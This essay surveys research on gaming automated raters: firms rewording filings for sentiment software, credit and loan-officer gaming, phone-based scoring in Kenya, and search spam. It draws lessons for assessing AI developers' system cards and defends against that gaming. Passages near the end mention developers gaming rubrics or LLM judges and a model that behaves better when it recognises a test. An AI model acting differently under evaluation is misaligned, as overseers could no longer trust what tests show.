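At least some of the machines that downloaded filings were probably reading them and acting on them. Downloads alone are an imperfect measure of reading, since a bank can collect thousands of filings that no program ever analyses. But the heaviest downloaders among investors were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade on statistical models, and three more funds of that kind were in the top ten. The first profitable trade after a filing also came 13 to 22 seconds sooner for each additional standard deviation of machine readership.

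### Formatting for machines

Cao and colleagues scored the machine readability of filings on five features that affect how easily software can process them, such as whether it can separate tables from text. Filings with expected machine readership one standard deviation higher scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. Downloads by people had no such link with the score.

The working paper by Cao and colleagues compares two examples. A low-scoring 2005 report from the restaurant company Applebee's has a table with no code to mark where it begins and ends, and refers to more than ten exhibits in separate files. A high-scoring 2012 report from Bank of Hawaii has code that marks tables, rows and cells. A person would see little difference in a web browser.

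Cause and effect could run the other way if funds prefer to download filings that are easy to process. To check, the researchers used the proportion of working-age people with IT degrees in the states where a company's investors have their headquarters, which the company can't easily influence. Readability rose with that proportion too, by 0.12 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in it. A 2009 SEC rule that made companies tag their financial statements for software could also have raised readability, but average readability rose most steeply up to 2008, before the rule existed.

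Cao and colleagues distinguish this kind of formatting from managing tone, and regard it as harmless or even welcome. Better formatting makes the same facts easier to find. They also found that companies using more long words were less likely to improve their formatting, so some companies may prefer to be hard for both people and machines to read.

### Avoiding the words that software counts

Researchers had long measured the tone of company reports with a Harvard dictionary of general English. The finance researchers Loughran and McDonald found that almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in a financial report. In 2011 they published their own word list for financial documents, which became standard in software that measures tone.

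The two lists gave Cao and colleagues a way to separate writing for machines from writing for people. If companies were using fewer negative words because business was improving, the counts from both lists should have fallen. If companies were writing for the software, only the count from the new list should have fallen, and only after 2011, with the largest drop at companies that had many machine readers. In simplified form, the test was

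negative words per 100 words = β × machine readership × after + other terms

where "after" is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for filings up to 2010. (The researchers left out 2011.) The coefficient β shows how much further the count moved after 2011 at companies with more machine readers. The other terms allow for differences in size, profitability, debt, stock returns and so on.

For a company with machine readership one standard deviation higher, the coefficients imply these extra changes after 2011.

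| Word list | Average count per 10,000 words | Extra change, allowing for industry | Extra change, allowing for fixed differences between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran and McDonald (2011) | 163 | −11 | −9 |
| Harvard | 404 | +2 (not distinguishable from zero) | +5 |

The count from the new list fell by about an extra 5% of its average, while the Harvard count did not fall. In the last column the Harvard count rose, which suggests that companies replaced some of the listed words with synonyms that only the Harvard dictionary treats as negative. The draft describes this swap in reverse, but its figures suggest this direction. The researchers also plotted the gap between the two counts for the third of filings with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest. The gaps moved together until 2011 and then diverged.

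The words that became rarer after 2011 include "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged". The ten words that fell most in percentage terms appeared 10% to 35% less often. Those figures cover all companies, so they include changes that had nothing to do with machine readers. Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of words that convey legal trouble, uncertainty, and too much or too little confidence. Companies with many machine readers cut back on words from all of these lists after 2011.

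An extra cut of 5% is modest, given that replacing a word takes almost no effort. But that figure excludes any cut that all companies made equally, and the draft notes a general decline in negative words. Legal risk may also have limited the response, which was 40% smaller in the quarter of industries where lawsuits were most likely than elsewhere. The response was about a third larger at companies with the greatest need for outside finance, though the evidence for this is weaker. Both results are consistent with strategic classification.

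### Other explanations for the change

The year 2011 is only an approximate starting point, because Loughran and McDonald's paper had circulated online since 2009 and funds and companies could have used the list before the journal published it. But other researchers had cited the paper only 10 times before 2011, and 243 times by 2013. Use of the list probably spread gradually over those years, which is consistent with the results.

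Companies were also recovering from the financial crisis and may have had less bad news to report. Cao and colleagues allowed for accounting misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, and the result barely changed. Better news should also have reduced the Harvard count.

It is harder to rule out that companies were trying to impress people who judged language the way the software did. Companies with many machine readers tend to be larger and more actively traded, and they may have had advisers who followed the new research on which words worried investors. The main test doesn't measure whether companies with many human readers made the same cuts after 2011. The comparison of the two lists is good evidence that companies responded to the new list, or at least to the ideas behind it, but weaker evidence that managers had machines in mind.

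### Whether softer wording misled anyone

The study measures word choice, not mistakes by investors. A person learns much the same from "revised its earlier accounts" as from "restatement", but software that counts listed words would miss the first phrase. Any harm would therefore fall mainly on investors who relied on the count. They could correct for softer language if every company softened its wording equally, but the results suggest that companies didn't.

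Cao and colleagues report that the new list became less useful for predicting stock returns after 2011. Goodhart's law would predict this decline, but the same thing often happens when researchers publish any way of predicting returns, because traders act on the information until the advantage disappears. The results in the draft can't distinguish between these two explanations.

*The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* finds that the list's negative words also became less negative over time in annual reports. Software that gave each word a fixed weight would therefore have become less accurate, even for honest filings. *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?* describes quantitative investors turning to large language models after executives learned to adapt their language to the older software.

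### BERT and the human voice

Cao and colleagues looked for the same behaviour after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of a word's context. They used a version trained on financial documents to classify sentences in the part of each annual report where managers discuss results. After 2018, the share of negative sentences fell more at companies whose investors had greater AI capability. (The SEC's download logs had ended in 2017, so the researchers used investors' job advertisements and the local supply of IT graduates instead.)

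This test is weaker than the one based on word lists. It has only one year of data (2019) from after BERT's release, and no second measure for comparison, as the Harvard dictionary was in the word-list test. The paper that introduced the financial version of BERT is dated 2020, so managers probably couldn't have tested their 2019 reports on it, though they could have used something similar.

The researchers also ran recordings of 43,462 calls between companies and investors through software that rates emotion in speech. Managers of companies with one standard deviation more machine readers sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive, and slightly more excited. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how far earnings had beaten or missed forecasts. But they could not compare calls before and after an event like the publication of the word list, so managers with many machine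 readers may have sounded more positive for some other reason.

Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund company Man Group, has described being coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues also mention anecdotal reports that investor relations departments test draft disclosures on algorithms, but they don't estimate how common this is. An AI developer could likewise test ten drafts and publish the one that scores best.

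### Filings written for language models

Companies now write for language models, which are much more versatile than the earlier software that read filings. Trade publications and suppliers already offer advice on this. DFIN, which sells disclosure services, published *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026). IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) reports an academic finding that annual reports published as web pages influence language models' answers more than reports published as PDFs. Choosing a web page over a PDF is much like adding tags to a table, and it probably does no harm.

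Reordering a document can do more damage. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try to get a more favourable response from a language model by moving sections of an annual report without rewriting them. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) explains that this works because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students try to undo the bias. The article also says that some companies already draft filings so that models will miss or play down unwelcome information, but it names none and gives no figures.

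A model can also find a fact and then fail to use it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes a machine's ability to read a filing from the filing's usefulness for the machine's decisions. A company could therefore publish a perfectly tagged report in which bad news is easy to retrieve but has little effect on the model's conclusion. Tone may also matter, because *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) found that summaries by an earlier ChatGPT model exaggerated the positive or negative tone of the original. A small change in a filing's wording would then have a larger effect on the summary.

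Most of the newer research concerns companies that use AI to write, and its findings are mixed. *More Than Human* examined calls with investors from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-generated language was more positive, but that managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of American companies' filings. AI-generated sentences increased by 38% after ChatGPT's launch, and investors seemed to learn less from sections that relied more on AI drafting. The two findings are compatible because generic text can be uninformative even when no one intends to deceive.

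Companies may also respond by disclosing less. Bertomeu, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, presents a model in which AI readers sometimes invent information. This makes it harder for investors to tell when a company has deliberately withheld information, and it makes them trust companies' actual disclosures less, which reduces the reward for disclosing. The study tests the model using ChatGPT's launch and reports results consistent with it. If AI developers behaved the same way, selective disclosure would be a bigger problem than flattering language.

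### What carries over to system cards

AI developers will probably adapt their wording to a published scoring rule, as companies did with the word list. They may also adopt standard headings and formats, which would make system cards easier to search and compare.

The size of the effect is much harder to apply to system cards. Financial filings contain audited accounts, so a company that avoids the word "restatement" still has to publish the corrected figures. Annual reports also follow a standard structure, so a missing section is easy to notice. Joshua White, the SEC's chief economist, told Bloomberg Government that companies have to verify their disclosures and "stand behind" them. The main facts in a system card are not audited, and the developer has far more freedom to decide which tests to run and which results to publish. Cao and colleagues studied tone in documents whose main facts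 were largely fixed, so their 5% figure does not cover the changes in content that would matter most in a system card.

Companies in industries with more lawsuits responded less to machine readers, which suggests that AI developers would reword more freely if a misleading system card carried less legal risk than a misleading filing. It is unclear how much more freely, because every company in the study was subject to securities law, and industries with many lawsuits differ from others in many ways.

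An LLM judge would probably recognise the same claim in different words, so swapping synonyms should gain a developer less than it would against a word counter. But if a rubric gives credit for vague sentences, adding one is as easy as removing a negative word.

The study examined only how companies communicated, so it does not show whether scoring leads them to improve their practices. The nearest evidence is a finding about disclosure by Blankespoor (2019), cited in *Reading Is Not Using*, that companies supplied more detail after a rule made their filings easier to process. An AI developer might likewise publish more test results if software made them easier to use, which would help outsiders even if the developer ran no new tests.

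Assessors could use the two-list method. When an assessor publishes a new rubric, it could keep scoring system cards against an older one that covers the same topics but no longer counts towards the result. A developer that ran a new deception test and reported it fully should do better on both. If a developer's score rose only on the new rubric, rewording would be the more likely explanation. However, Cao and colleagues had thousands of companies to compare, and an assessor would have only a dozen or so leading developers.

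## Gaming of credit scores and bank rating models

Cao and colleagues showed that companies changed their wording, but their main test did not use a later event to check whether companies with softened filings were worse. Lenders can see whether borrowers repay or default, so lending is one of the best places to study how gaming affects a score.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

American cardholders can add an "authorised user", who may spend on the account but is not liable for the debt. The account's whole history appears on that person's credit record, including the years before they joined. Since the 1970s, a rule against credit discrimination has required lenders to consider such accounts when the user is the cardholder's spouse, because many married women had no credit record in their own names. But lenders report authorised users to the credit bureaus without saying which ones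 are spouses, so scoring models traditionally counted them all.

In 2007, companies began selling places on strangers' credit card accounts. The buyer paid a fee, part of which went to the account holder, and the account's history appeared on the buyer's credit record. The buyer received no card or account number. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) estimated how much such a purchase could raise a credit score. The three worked at the Federal Reserve and used a model its staff had built to imitate commercial scoring models, with scores from 0 to 100 that show a borrower's percentile. They added one imaginary card account, opened in 1987 with a $15,000 limit and no missed payments, to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003.

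Bought credit history raised the average score by 6.9 points, and it helped people with short or sparse records more than people with recent missed payments. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9, and people with no more than two accounts of their own gained about 19. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest category, moved up to the next category, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent missed payments did.

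These are potential gains. The study's records predate the trade in authorised-user accounts, so it can't show how many people bought a credit history or how often those buyers defaulted. The evidence of harm came from the rating agency Fitch, which examined mortgage defaults in 2007 and found authorised-user accounts on the records of borrowers who had defaulted despite high scores.

Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, responded by giving these accounts less weight, and VantageScore leaves them out altogether. The change reduces overall accuracy only slightly. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without the accounts, a standard measure of how well it separates good borrowers from bad ones fell from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, who also had the most to gain from buying one. A scorer that gives less weight to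 something people can buy therefore loses information about the people it knows least about. The same would apply to a new AI developer with only one or two system cards.

### Loan officers who kept trying

Employees sometimes game their own organisation's model. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank. Loan officers entered each applicant's income, costs, assets and debts, and a model returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system automatically rejected applications rated worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't overrule it, but they could change an entry and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether customers repaid.

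On 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, one officer handled an application for €4,000 like this.

| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer withdrew it |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
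| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan made |

The entry of €19,000 suggests that the officer knew €10,000 was wrong. But officers also rerun applications to correct honest mistakes, so the researchers needed a way to distinguish manipulation from correction. They used a change the bank made on 1 January 2009, when worries about the economy led it to tighten the cut-off from 14 to 11 without changing the officers' sales targets.

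| First rating | Ratings requested per application, cut-off 14 | Ratings requested per application, cut-off 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The extra attempts moved with the cut-off, which honest corrections would have had no reason to do. Default rates also suggest gaming. Under the old cut-off, 12.15% of loans with a final rating of exactly 14 defaulted within a year if the officer had requested more than two ratings, compared with 7.09% of other loans with that rating. Under the new cut-off, the corresponding figures at a rating of 11 were 10.11% and 7.83%. Away from the cut-off, the number of attempts made no significant difference to default rates.

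Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession and when the officer had lowered the applicant's reported debts or costs. An officer can reduce reported debts just by leaving some out, but needs a payslip or other document to support extra income.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. Berg and colleagues could study the earlier ones because one risk-management system archived every attempt, which officers generally didn't know. Without that archive, the bank would have seen high default rates at the cut-off but not the reruns behind them. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version, puts the cost at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. It recommends that banks either fix the incentives or build strong checks for false entries, neither of which the bank did during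 the study.

Paying loan officers by volume seems to have loosened their lending standards. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) report in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* that when a lender switched officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay, their loan origination rate rose by 31% and the default rate on their loans rose by 28%.

An AI developer that scores ten drafts and publishes the best one does something similar, though it may be changing only the wording, not the facts. The assessor could keep an archive like the bank's if it hosted the only copy of the scoring tool.

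### Mortgages chosen for what investors could see

American mortgage lenders could game investors' pricing models without entering false data. After 2000, lenders increasingly sold their subprime loans to investors, who priced them from recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A careful lender also learns things that are hard to prove to others, such as that a borrower may soon lose their job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Rajan, Seru and Vig argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009) that lenders stopped looking for such information because investors wouldn't pay for it.

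Suppose a check costs $200 and saves an average of $1,000 in losses on a loan that the lender keeps. A lender that keeps every loan will run the check. One that expects to sell 90% of its loans, without knowing which, saves only $100 per loan on average and will skip it. If lenders expect to sell more than 80% of their loans and so skip the check, approved borrowers can become more likely to default even though the recorded facts about them are all true and look the same as before.

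The loan data fit this account. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were using little else. A model of defaults built from loans made between 1997 and 2000 predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 onwards, and the errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, about whom the unrecorded information would have been most useful. They were smaller for loans with full documents on the borrower's job, income and assets.

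Falling house prices, the obvious rival explanation, don't seem to account for all of the model's error. The model already predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. About half of the error remained after the researchers allowed for price changes and kept updating the model, though that half could still include the effects of other changes in the market. A version built only from early loans did well on loans from 1999 and 2000, so the method itself wasn't obviously at fault.

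In November 2007, after the crisis had begun, the rating agency S&P changed its default model, raising predicted defaults on loans without documents by about 60%.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe an incentive for lenders to make loans that look good on the reported characteristics even when the unreported ones are poor. If a safety check isn't in any rubric, an AI developer could likewise drop it without writing anything untrue or lowering its score.

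### A rule that expects gaming

Lenders in Kenya use people's phone records to decide who gets a small loan, and borrowers have learned to game these decisions. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a scoring rule could account for gaming in advance. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app inferred about them, such as whether they had a high income.

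To build the rule, they first had to measure how easily people could change each kind of behaviour. In some weeks, participants earned nothing extra for changing how they used their phones, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app offered a random reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that the cost of a change grows with the square of its size, which gives

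observed behaviour = natural behaviour + reward per action / cost

The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a reward of one cent per text would produce about 29 extra texts a week (1/0.035), while one cent per call would produce about two extra calls. People at the 90th percentile of ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as people at the 10th, so texts became a noisier signal once people were paid to send them, as Frankel and Kartik's model predicts.

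A standard rule chooses its intercept a and weight b to make this error as small as possible, on average, for people's natural behaviour:

(correct payment − a − b × natural behaviour)²

The new rule minimises the error on the behaviour that the rule itself will cause:

(correct payment − a − b × (natural behaviour + b / cost))²

The standard rule for income paid people more for making more calls and sending fewer texts. The new rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters, and moved some of that weight to evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

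The researchers then assigned people at random to one of the two rules and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. Participants with a secret rule knew only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, say, the app guessed that they were high earners, while those with a disclosed rule saw the formula and a calculator. In an example from the appendix of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

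| Typical error in payments, all targets combined | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, disclosed rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the new rule and disclosing it limited the increase to 9.3%. The new rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant for all targets combined, but not for income alone. Its small advantage when the rules were secret could be due to chance.

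Secrecy worked largely because people guessed badly. When they didn't know the rule, the average change in behaviour went the wrong way in 61% of comparisons, whereas with disclosure it went the right way in 75%. But each challenge lasted only a week. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows what a determined party can learn in a few months, and an AI company has more resources than he did.

An assessor of AI developers could borrow the method, but it would have to measure how easy each rubric item is to inflate. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, some with PhDs in related fields, to predict how easily Kenyans would change each behaviour, and the correlation between the predictions and the measurements was only 0.30. An assessor's guesses about its rubric may be no more accurate. The method also needs correct answers to learn from. The researchers had these from surveys and phone records,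 but an assessor of AI developers does not have them.

### Who gamed, and what gave them away

| Case | Who gamed | What changed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised users | Borrowers, through brokers | Account history on the credit record | Defaults by high scorers |
| European bank | The bank's own loan officers | Mainly debts and costs | An archive of every attempt, matched with defaults |
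| US mortgages | Lenders selling to investors | Checks that investors couldn't see | More defaults than predicted |
| Kenya | Phone users | Calls and texts | A record of behaviour without rewards |

At the bank and in the mortgage market, scores could be gamed without the borrower doing anything wrong. An assessor that watches only AI developers could similarly miss gaming by consultants who sell wording that scores well, or by its own staff, if high scores help them bring in more business.

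Loan officers changed the inputs that outsiders couldn't easily check. Leaving information out was especially convenient, and omitting a customer's debts is much like an AI developer omitting a bad test result. Officers requested fewer ratings for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on the bank's own account records, which officers couldn't edit. A rubric that relies on other organisations' records of a developer's models should have the same advantage.

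In all four cases, the researchers or the industry needed information beyond the scores to detect the gaming, and in three cases they used data on defaults.

### What would count as a default

Even in lending, outcomes take time to appear. The European bank's study counted defaults over 12 months, and the Federal Reserve's model used 18. In the mortgage market, the errors began with loans made in 2001, more than six years before S&P's correction. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study, adds that some scores, such as ratings of hospitals and universities, have no definite right answer to learn from. It also warns that a social media platform could take years to discover that foreign actors had gamed its ranking system.

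Safety disclosures have no single equivalent of default, because a system card makes several kinds of claim. The delays below are rough judgements.

| Claim in a system card | What could expose it if false | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request | Outsiders try the requests | Days after release |
| The model falsified data in 0.17% of test runs | Outsiders repeat the test | Weeks, if the developer shares the test |
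| Staff review the model's risky actions | An inspection or a whistleblower | Months or years, perhaps never |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | A catastrophe | Perhaps never |

Some claims are therefore easier to check than a loan. If a model's true rate of falsifying data were 1% instead of 0.17%, outsiders who ran the same test 1,000 times would expect about 10 failures instead of 2. (A model that recognised the test might still behave better than it does in ordinary use.)

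The claims that matter most are much harder to check. Suppose "low" means a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and "very low" means 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely in the first case and 99% in the second, so that record would hardly help an assessor decide which description was right.

Less severe incidents are more frequent, but there are few models to compare. Suppose serious incidents affected 7.09% of models with honest system cards and 12.15% of models with gamed ones, the same as the loan default rates under the bank's old cut-off. An assessor would need about 530 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The bank received that many loan applications in about four days. An industry that released 50 major models a year, half of each kind, would take 21 years to release enough of them, and by then the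 developers, their models and the rubric would have changed.

A lender also sees every missed payment for itself, whereas an AI developer is often the first to know that its model has failed. The developer's staff may then decide whether to call the failure an incident and what to publish about it.

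## Gaming of search rankings

Site owners have kept finding ways to push weak pages up Google's rankings, even though Google has had fast feedback on its results since the late 1990s. When someone opens a result and comes straight back for another, a search engine gets a hint within seconds that it ranked the page too high, while a bank waits months or years to learn that it scored a borrower wrongly. The contest between Google and site owners is the longest public record of an automated rater and the people it rates.

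Site owners were manipulating search rankings before Google existed. *Inside PageRank* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 2005) cites papers from 1997 and 1998 on what people then called search engine persuasion or web spamming. Early search engines mostly matched the words in a query to the words on a page, which the page's owner controlled. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), which introduced Google, reported that site owners abused any text their visitors couldn't see and that numerous companies already specialised in manipulating search engines.

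### PageRank and farmed links

Brin and Page looked for evidence that a page's owner couldn't write, and found it in links from other people's pages. Their PageRank formula treats a link as a citation, and gives more credit for a citation from an important page:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C is the number of links on each of them, and d is usually 0.85. Each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives 0.15, whether or not other pages link to it. Since each score depends on others, the software recalculates them all repeatedly until they barely change.

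| Links to a shop's page | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One from an ordinary page (score 1, five links) | 0.15 + 0.85 × 1/5 | 0.32 |
| The same, plus one bought from a popular page (score 10, 20 links) | 0.32 + 0.85 × 10/20 | 0.75 |
| The ordinary link, plus 100 from a link farm | 0.32 + 100 × 0.85 × 0.15 | 13.07 |

A link farm is a set of pages that someone creates to link to another page. In this example, no one links to the farm pages, so each has only the minimum score of 0.15, and each has a single link, to the shop. A hundred of them still raise the shop's score far more than a link from a popular page does, because every new page brings its own 0.15.

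In the 1998 paper, Brin and Page write that a variation on this formula, in which only one page or a chosen group of pages receives the 0.15, can make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". The farm pages would then have a score of zero and nothing to pass on. The paper reports no test of this, and the variation does not stop anyone from buying a link on a page that has earned its score.

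A rubric that gives AI developers points for outside evaluation has the same two weaknesses. A developer could collect praise from obscure evaluation groups, or it could pay a respected group for a lenient report. A list of trusted evaluators would solve only the first problem.

Brin and Page had other defences against gaming. Repeating a word on a page raised the page's score only up to a point, and they designed the ranking so that no single factor had too much influence. They also saved trusted users' grades of search results and checked each change in the ranking against those grades. An assessor of AI developers could similarly check each change in its scoring method against a set of system cards that experts have graded by hand.

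### J. C. Penney's links

In the months before Christmas 2010, the American department store J. C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google's results for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other products. It ranked above Samsonite in searches for Samsonite carry-on luggage. David Segal of *The New York Times* asked Doug Pierce, a search consultant, to find out why, and published the answer in February 2011. Pierce found 2,015 pages containing phrases such as "evening dresses" that linked to Penney's page for dresses. Many of the pages were on sites that had nothing to do with clothes, including one about casinos and one about property in Bulgaria.

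The scheme exploited both the number of links and their wording. Google's original design associates a link's text with the page it leads to because, as Brin and Page explain, other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does. This reasoning fails when the owner, or someone working for the owner, chooses the text.

Google confirmed that the links broke its rules and manually demoted Penney on the evening of 9 February. Within two hours the store fell from 1st to 71st for the Samsonite search. Its average position across 59 searches fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February. Penney said it had not authorised or known about the links, and fired its search consultants. It regained its rankings about 90 days later.

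Google's staff had already caught Penney's site breaking the rules three times, most recently in November 2010, but missed the larger scheme until a reporter called. There is no sign that the demotion hurt anyone by mistake. The scheme hurt competitors that Penney had outranked during the Christmas season, and a later correction couldn't recover their lost sales.

### Panda and Penguin

Later that month Google released Panda, an update that addressed page quality. Content farms were publishing huge numbers of shallow articles to match popular searches. Google asked people questions about sites, such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card, and then built software to tell the sites they trusted from the rest. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of American searches.

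Google could check Panda against data it had not used to build the update. Users of its Chrome browser could install a tool for blocking sites they disliked, and Panda demoted 84% of the few dozen sites they blocked most. Some of its other demotions look like errors. Cult of Mac, a news site about Apple products, lost much of its traffic from Google, complained publicly and soon recovered. A site without a large audience to complain to might have waited longer.

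Google's Penguin update of April 2012 demoted sites for link schemes and for stuffing pages with search terms, and affected about 3.1% of searches in English. Some of the owners it hurt had hired a consultant years earlier without knowing how the consultant got results. Even after they removed the links, their sites could not recover until Google ran the software again, which once took nearly two years.

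Penguin also gave people a reason to buy bad links for their competitors. Google played down that risk, but in October 2012 it gave site owners a tool for listing links they wanted it to disregard. In September 2016 it made Penguin run continuously and usually discount spam links instead of demoting the whole site. Site owners then had much less to fear from links planted by rivals.

### Renting a newspaper's reputation

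By the early 2020s, some companies were publishing their pages on sites that Google already ranked highly. Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to carry its content. (SEO stands for search engine optimisation, which means raising a site's rankings.) Users and software both treat the lender's page as the trusted site's own work, so the lender benefits from a real reputation that it did nothing to earn.

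In March 2024 Google banned the practice, which it called "site reputation abuse", as one of three additions to its spam rules (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). It gave site owners until May to comply, according to the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2024). Google enforced the ban through manual actions, which are penalties imposed after a review by staff. Search Engine Roundtable reported a wave of these penalties against European sites in January 2025 (*Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe*, 2025).

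In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy after publishers complained that they were losing revenue, RTÉ reported. The Commission said its monitoring indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners, which it called "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). According to the Commission's account in The Current, some of these pages fell so far that they became practically invisible. The investigation concerned whether Google treated publishers fairly and without discrimination, as the EU's Digital Markets Act requires of the largest platforms.

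Google replied that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. It also argued that smaller sites suffer when a competitor can pay to use another site's ranking. Both sides have a point, because a newspaper's page of discount codes can be a useful service or a front for another business, and outsiders can't always tell which. Neither side published a count of the honest pages the policy had demoted.

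Google offered the Commission changes in the spring of 2026 but did not publish them in full, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) noted. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then announced that from 30 August manual actions under the policy would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those users, Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that the section ranks independently over time. Eligible site owners who dispute a decision can now go to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

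Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is. According to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, the Commission's spokesman welcomed the repeal of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers" and said the Commission would monitor the replacement. Breaches of the Act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

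### Ignoring a gamed signal or punishing it

The 2016 Penguin update and the 2026 European change both replaced a penalty with the loss of an unearned advantage. Rijo compares the new European treatment to withdrawing a subsidy. The milder approach makes mistakes less harmful but also makes gaming less risky.

Suppose a page of discount codes would earn 30 units on its own site and 70 on a newspaper's site, and that the placement costs 10. If Google never notices, the owner of the page ends up 30 units better off than if the page had stayed on its own site. If Google immediately treats the page as separate from the newspaper's site, the page earns 30 and the owner has wasted the 10 paid for placement. If Google removes the page from its results, the owner loses the 30 units as well.

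| Google's response | Owner's loss if caught | Share Google must catch to make renting unprofitable | Loss to an honest page treated this way by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 10 | More than 75% | 40 |
| Removal from results | 40 | More than 43% | 70 |

Separation therefore suits a rater that detects most gaming but often can't tell whether a particular case is honest. An assessor of AI developers could likewise give no points for a vague sentence instead of deducting points. It would not have to prove that the developer meant to mislead anyone. But a developer would then lose almost nothing by adding vague sentences, which cost far less than renting space in a newspaper.

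A judge that recognises a well-known laboratory might read its claims more generously. The assessor could remove the names of companies and models before scoring, so that the judge scores each claim on its evidence.

### Spam in searches for product reviews

These updates don't show whether Google was succeeding. *Is Google Getting Worse?*, a 2024 study by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, investigated this by tracking the results for 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Reviewers often earn a commission through affiliate links when a reader buys something, so they profit from a high ranking whether or not they have tried the product.

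A small share of the product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, but most of those in the search results did. The researchers compared the two by running the same searches through a plain search system on a large stored copy of the web. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised, carry more affiliate links and show signs of simpler, more repetitive text. Google's updates noticeably reduced the spam, but the effect was mostly short-lived. Still, Google's results had improved somewhat by the end of the year and were better than those of the other two search engines.

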